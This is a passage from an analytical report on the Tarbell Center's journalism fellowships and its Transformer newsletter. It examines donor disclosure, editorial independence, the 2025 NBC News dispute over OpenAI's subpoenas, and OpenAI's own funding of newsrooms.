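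*Transformer* says it had more than 6,000 subscribers around the time of its relaunch and more than 11,000 by spring 2026, with particular growth in Washington. That growth is fast but well behind the original plan in Tarbell's 2025 appeal, which was to reach more than 40,000 subscribers as part of its expansion for 2026. By spring, *Transformer* was aiming for more than 20,000 by the end of the year.

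Subscriber totals also show little about who is reading. Tarbell wants *Transformer* to inform decision-makers in government and industry, and growth in Washington is a promising sign. In one of the warmest comments under the Tarbell Center appeal, Charbel-Raphael Segerie, who runs a French AI safety organisation, called the newsletter "critical epistemic infrastructure for the community". If he meant the AI safety community, he was praising its service to people who already take the risks seriously.

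Tarbell appears to still own *Transformer*. The publication's pages describe Tarbell as its publisher and parent organisation, and the civic technology directory still listed it as a Tarbell project in July 2026. By October, the main menu of Tarbell's website linked to the fellowship, grants and residencies but not to *Transformer*. This could be an early sign of a separation, but it is weak evidence of a change in ownership because *Transformer* has its own website and brand.

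## The dispute over whether Tarbell-funded journalism is independent

### The NBC News story

In October 2025 NBC News published a story by a Tarbell fellow reporting that OpenAI, as part of its lawsuit with Elon Musk, had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. The critics covered in the story included the Future of Life Institute, a Tarbell donor. NBC disclosed that connection only after OpenAI complained.

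Other outlets covered the same dispute that month. On 10 October Fortune (2025) reported that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a policy nonprofit with three full-time employees, had accused OpenAI of using intimidation to undermine SB 53, a California bill on AI safety. OpenAI had served two subpoenas in August, one addressed to Encode and the other to Calvin himself, according to Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, played them down as routine fact-finding. Futurism later quoted Tyler Johnston, founder of the advocacy group The Midas Project, who said OpenAI had asked about every former employee, congressional office and potential investor his group had spoken to. NBC therefore had ordinary reasons to cover the subject, whoever was paying its reporter. (By October 2026, Fortune was a Tarbell partner too.)

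OpenAI complained privately. It objected to who had paid for the reporting, not to the reporting itself, according to Tani (2025) in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*. NBC then quietly added a disclosure that Tarbell paid the fellow's salary and that the institute provided part of Tarbell's funding, according to *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, a critical Washington Examiner article from November 2025. OpenAI declined to comment when Tani asked about the complaint.

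The institute had given Tarbell $150,000, probably about 2% of Tarbell's recorded income at the time. That estimate is based on the roughly $6.7 million donors had given by the end of 2025, excluding two large Coefficient grants that probably came later. If Coefficient's $2.9 million grant from that year also arrived after the story, the institute's share was closer to 4%. By November 2026, its share had fallen to 0.6%.

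A donor that supplies 2% of the money has little power over Tarbell, and neither Tani nor the Examiner reported any attempt by the institute to shape the story. But NBC had a reason to disclose the gift whatever its size, because the institute was on one side of the dispute. NYU Ethics and Journalism's *Ethically Navigating Editorial Relationships with Newsroom Donors* recommends covering a donor neither more nor less favourably than anyone else. Readers can't judge whether a newsroom has done that without knowing who its donors are.

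### What Tarbell's rules require

Crosson describes one firewall between donors and Tarbell's work and another between Tarbell and the news organisations it funds, Abu-Fadel reported in October 2026. Tarbell also names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks partner newsrooms to disclose its support.

Tarbell's firewalls and donor list are commitments about its own conduct. Crosson has described no outside body that enforces them, and only the donor list is easy for an outsider to check. The last rule is only a request, so a newsroom can ignore it and keep its fellow. It isn't clear whether Tarbell was already making this request when NBC published its story.

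The donor list is also imprecise and omits smaller gifts. Tarbell reported the Future of Life Institute's gift as between $100,000 and $1 million, according to the Washington Examiner. From that range, a reader in 2025 could not have told whether the institute supplied less than 2% of Tarbell's money or more than 10%. The threshold for listing donors is fairly high compared with that of one nonprofit newsroom described by Columbia Journalism Review, which lists everyone who gives $1,000 or more. Tarbell fellows have interviewed Marius Hobbhahn for stories, but the $10,000 he recommended would fall just outside Tarbell's disclosure rule.

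The firewall between Tarbell and newsrooms protects editorial independence better for fellowships than for grants. Tarbell selects the fellows, but editors at the newsroom decide which stories they work on. Crosson told Tani that Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". But applicants for reporting grants propose a particular piece of work, and Tarbell decides whether to fund it. Tarbell can therefore have a large say in which stories reporters can afford to write, even if it has no involvement in the drafts.

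### Influence over stories and over the beat

The most serious accusation, that donors influence what fellows write, has the least evidence behind it. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media, which owns The Verge, told Tani that fellows answer to the newsroom's editors, not Tarbell. None would discuss it on the record. Naina Bajekal, Coefficient's communications director and a former executive editor of TIME, said Coefficient was not involved in coverage decisions. Kevin Roose said Tarbell had not interfered editorially when it worked with Casey Newton's Platformer.

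All of these people had an interest in saying so. But the critics haven't identified a story that Tarbell or a donor changed. The Examiner, which was looking for bias, acknowledged that fellows' articles go through the same fact-checking as their colleagues' work.

Money can still affect reporters without anyone giving them instructions. A fellow who hopes Tarbell will fund an extension has a reason not to spend months investigating Coefficient, which provides most of Tarbell's funding. Tani found that some fellows' stories were positive about AI and that others were critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic, which counts against the idea that fellows write for one side. A tough investigation of Coefficient by a Tarbell fellow would be stronger evidence of independence. Politico has published a series of critical stories about Coefficient, so reporters can clearly pursue the subject.

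Even if every fellow wrote with complete freedom, Tarbell would still affect the news by paying for more AI reporters. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, warns that grants tied to a foundation's chosen subjects can affect the mix of topics an outlet covers. It quotes Maria Ronderos, director of a Latin American centre for investigative journalism, who imagined a grant for a climate change project in Hitler's Germany. The project would be important, she said, but it would distort journalism's duty to society.

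NBC is a much milder example. The Washington Examiner pointed out that the network announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after its Tarbell fellow arrived. If a newsroom cuts jobs while a donor funds one on the AI beat, AI will make up a larger share of its coverage, even if no editor decided that it should.

Tarbell can't really deny this effect, because it is the program's purpose. In 2025 the Tarbell Center told donors that it wanted AI reporting to be at least as urgent as climate reporting. It defends this by arguing that newsrooms were covering AI too little to begin with. Nonprofit newsrooms commonly accept money of this kind. The Institute for Nonprofit News's standards, which appear in Mountain State Spotlight's *Editorial Independence Policy*, let a newsroom consider donations for particular topics but require it to keep full authority over editorial content. A host newsroom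 can meet that standard and still cover AI more than it would have chosen to. Tarbell's donors and critics disagree about how important AI is compared with whatever else the newsroom might have covered, which determines whether the extra coverage corrects a gap or creates an imbalance.

### Selection and training

Tarbell's promise not to select fellows for "ideological alignment" is in tension with its 2025 appeal on Manifund, where many donors are effective altruists. Tarbell treated journalists' scepticism about AI risk as a problem in that appeal, and blamed it mainly on their not having studied the evidence.

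Both statements can be sincere. An assessor who thinks the evidence for serious risk is strong will expect people who understand AI to worry about it, and can select for understanding without consciously selecting for worry. But the same assessor may take a sceptical answer as a sign that the applicant hasn't read enough. Removing names from writing samples doesn't prevent this, because assessors can still see the applicant's opinion in the writing.

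At least one donor, like Tarbell's critics, saw its journalism as a way to change public opinion. Nick Saraev, who gave $1,000, commented under the appeal that "publicly validating concepts like misalignment" (when AI systems pursue goals their designers didn't intend) could increase concern about risks that most people still considered science fiction. His donation was small, and he didn't speak for Tarbell.

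Tarbell has a reasonable reply, which is that reporters should know the research on a subject whether or not it persuades them. Hobbhahn found that fellows pressed him on the limitations of his work, which suggests that the training doesn't make them credulous. Crosson also told the Examiner that Tarbell supports journalism "from a wide range of perspectives". Publishing the course's reading list and a full list of its speakers would cost Tarbell almost nothing and would let outsiders see how much time fellows spend on the best sceptical arguments.

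### Free labour and what readers know

Tani reported that accelerationists, who want AI development to proceed quickly with few restrictions, think news organisations that take Tarbell fellows are accepting free labour and favouring an ideology in return. A media executive whose outlet had worked with Tarbell said OpenAI was "looking for a conspiracy, instead of inward".

The executive may be right about OpenAI's motives, but free labour is a problem even without a conspiracy. An editor normally has to decide whether a reporter is worth the salary, and has much less to weigh when the reporter is free. A newsroom that depends on free reporters also has a reason to stay on good terms with whoever pays them.

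Semafor, where Tani is media editor, took a Tarbell fellow in 2025 and ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. Tani disclosed this in his article but didn't explain it, so it would be unfair to hold it against either the fellow or Tarbell. It does show that a host can end an agreement early, though a newsroom that has just laid off staff might find that harder.

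The complaint that readers aren't told who is paying has the best support, because NBC's story first appeared without the disclosure. The American Press Institute's principles for nonprofit newsrooms say the public should know who paid for the journalism. Tarbell leaves disclosure to its hosts, many of which are commercial companies, and these are less likely than nonprofits to have a rule on it. In a survey that Columbia Journalism Review reported, 68% of 293 nonprofit news organisations had a written policy on disclosing funders, while 72% of 138 for-profit newsrooms that had accepted grants had no policy on it.

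A disclosure that names only Tarbell wouldn't be enough either. *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (Tofel, 2026) advises newsrooms that build AI tools with an AI company's money to name the company as well as any intermediary that passed the money on. The same reasoning applies to Tarbell, whose name won't mean much to most readers. Coefficient matters more here than the Future of Life Institute because of the size of its gifts and because Tani describes it as having ties to Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. Readers of a damaging story about OpenAI might well want to know about those ties.

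Tarbell could make disclosure a condition of every placement and grant. Requiring a sentence about funding would not give Tarbell control over the reporting, so the firewall does not justify leaving disclosure optional.

### What the two investigations found

The Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows. It found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics and that many of their angles were popular with safety advocates in effective altruism. But it didn't say how many articles it reviewed or how many covered each topic, and it didn't compare the fellows with other reporters. Regulation was a major part of AI news in 2025, so reporters with no connection to Tarbell probably wrote about it often too.

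The Examiner also counted stories on a very wide range of topics as evidence, including deepfakes, cheating, bigotry in AI models, chatbots that might encourage eating disorders, and the electricity use of data centres. Many critics of AI who have no interest in the risk of human extinction worry about these things, and some think effective altruists worry about them too little. With a category this broad, almost any unfavourable story about AI would support the Examiner's case.

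The Examiner treated favourable stories similarly. The fellow at the *South China Morning Post* reported that AI had made a Chinese company's research more efficient, and a few days later covered a study of how chatbots' flattery might harm mental health. The Examiner cited this as an example of fellows who write positive stories but often write negative ones as well, a description that would fit most technology reporters.

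Tani's December article has better evidence about how the placements work, because he spoke to people at several host newsrooms. He credited fellows with "legitimately newsworthy scoops", but advised editors to think twice before taking journalists whose pay comes from an organisation with an ideological point of view, at a time when trust in the media is at a record low. That advice concerns how the arrangement looks to readers and would be sensible even if every story were fair, so it is not evidence that the stories are slanted. An expert on ethics in nonprofit media declined to give Tani an opinion because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

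A proper comparison would start with all the AI stories that host newsrooms published while a fellow was working there. Researchers would remove the bylines and ask readers with different views on AI risk to record each story's topic, the companies criticised and the people quoted. They could then compare the fellows with colleagues who covered AI for the same outlet in the same months. Two especially useful measures would be how often each group quoted people from organisations that Coefficient funds and whether fellows criticised OpenAI more harshly than Anthropic.

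If each of the 16 fellows in the 2025 cohort wrote one story a week for nine months, there would be about 600 stories to study. That is enough to detect a large difference, although a few unusual reporters could still distort the result.

This wouldn't measure the effect of paying for the beat, since a fellow could write as colleagues do while the newsroom published far more about AI than before. To measure that effect, researchers would need to count each host's AI stories before and during the placement and check whether the number rose faster than at similar newsrooms without a fellow. Applicants' writing samples could help separate the effects of selection and training. If successful applicants already wrote more about catastrophic risk than those who narrowly missed out, selection would be the more likely cause. A gap that appeared only after the course would more likely come from the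 training or the placement. Tarbell collects these samples and could share them with researchers if the applicants agreed.

### OpenAI's own gifts, and rules for funders

OpenAI also funds journalism, and the amount is close to the total Tarbell has raised. Tofel, who used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, says OpenAI has given US newsrooms $25 million in cash over the last few years, and he calls it the largest corporate supporter of American journalism. Some of the money went through the American Journalism Project and the Lenfest Institute, which Tofel occasionally advises.

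Tofel thinks OpenAI almost certainly sees this spending as marketing and public relations, which might also weaken support for regulating or taxing the company. He tells newsrooms that accept the money to invest as much in holding AI companies to account. He trusts editors to stay independent, but he warns that larger gifts increase the temptation "not to bite the hand offering it".

The two sets of gifts pay for different things. Lenfest's program helps newsrooms experiment with AI and hire people to work on it, and OpenAI doubled its support for Lenfest's fellowships in September 2026. In *The Lenfest AI Collaborative has additional funding*, Werdmuller (2026) wrote that, as a technology director at ProPublica, he had hired two of these fellows and never felt pressure to abandon ProPublica's careful approach to AI. Like Roose's account of Tarbell, his account offers only limited reassurance,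 because both come from people whose organisations benefited.

OpenAI has the more obvious conflict of interest because it pays organisations that report on it, though Tarbell's funding affects the coverage more directly, since it goes to the reporters who write about AI. OpenAI's complaint to NBC looks selective given its own funding, but NBC's readers were still entitled to the disclosure.

Tofel's general view of donors would favour accepting Tarbell's money. He has long resisted vetting donors for their politics and says he would have taken a cheque for ProPublica from the Koch family's interests, which fund conservative causes. He also worries much less about individual philanthropists who made their money from AI than about AI companies, partly because he expects there to be many such philanthropists with different motives. Tarbell doesn't yet have that range of funders, since it relies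 mainly on one grantmaker.

The Poynter Institute, which trains journalists, has published advice for organisations that fund journalism, as Tarbell does. Editor and Publisher's *Poynter releases new conflict of interest guidelines for journalism funders*, from November 2026, describes a free toolkit with practical guidance and a policy that funders can adapt. Poynter is concerned that a funder's donors, staff and board members often have deep ties to organisations that newsrooms cover. It doesn't consider these ties wrong in themselves, but wants funders to have clear policies for them.

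Tarbell's firewalls and donor list, as Crosson describes them, only partly meet this concern. They limit interference and reveal large donors but don't address staff members' personal ties. Sawyer Bernath, Tarbell's operations director, also sits on the boards of FAR AI, which researches AI safety, and SecureBio, which works on preventing biological disasters. Reporters who cover AI risk could easily write about either organization. An obvious precaution would be for Bernath to stay out of decisions on grant proposals that concern either one.

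Conflicts of interest are harder to flag in fellows' stories, because Tarbell would have to know what a fellow was working on before it could warn the editor, and the firewall is supposed to keep it out of discussions about stories. Tarbell could instead give each host newsroom, before the placement starts, a list of its own donors, the exact amounts they gave, and its staff's outside positions. An editor at NBC could then have spotted the Future of Life Institute's donation before the story ran.
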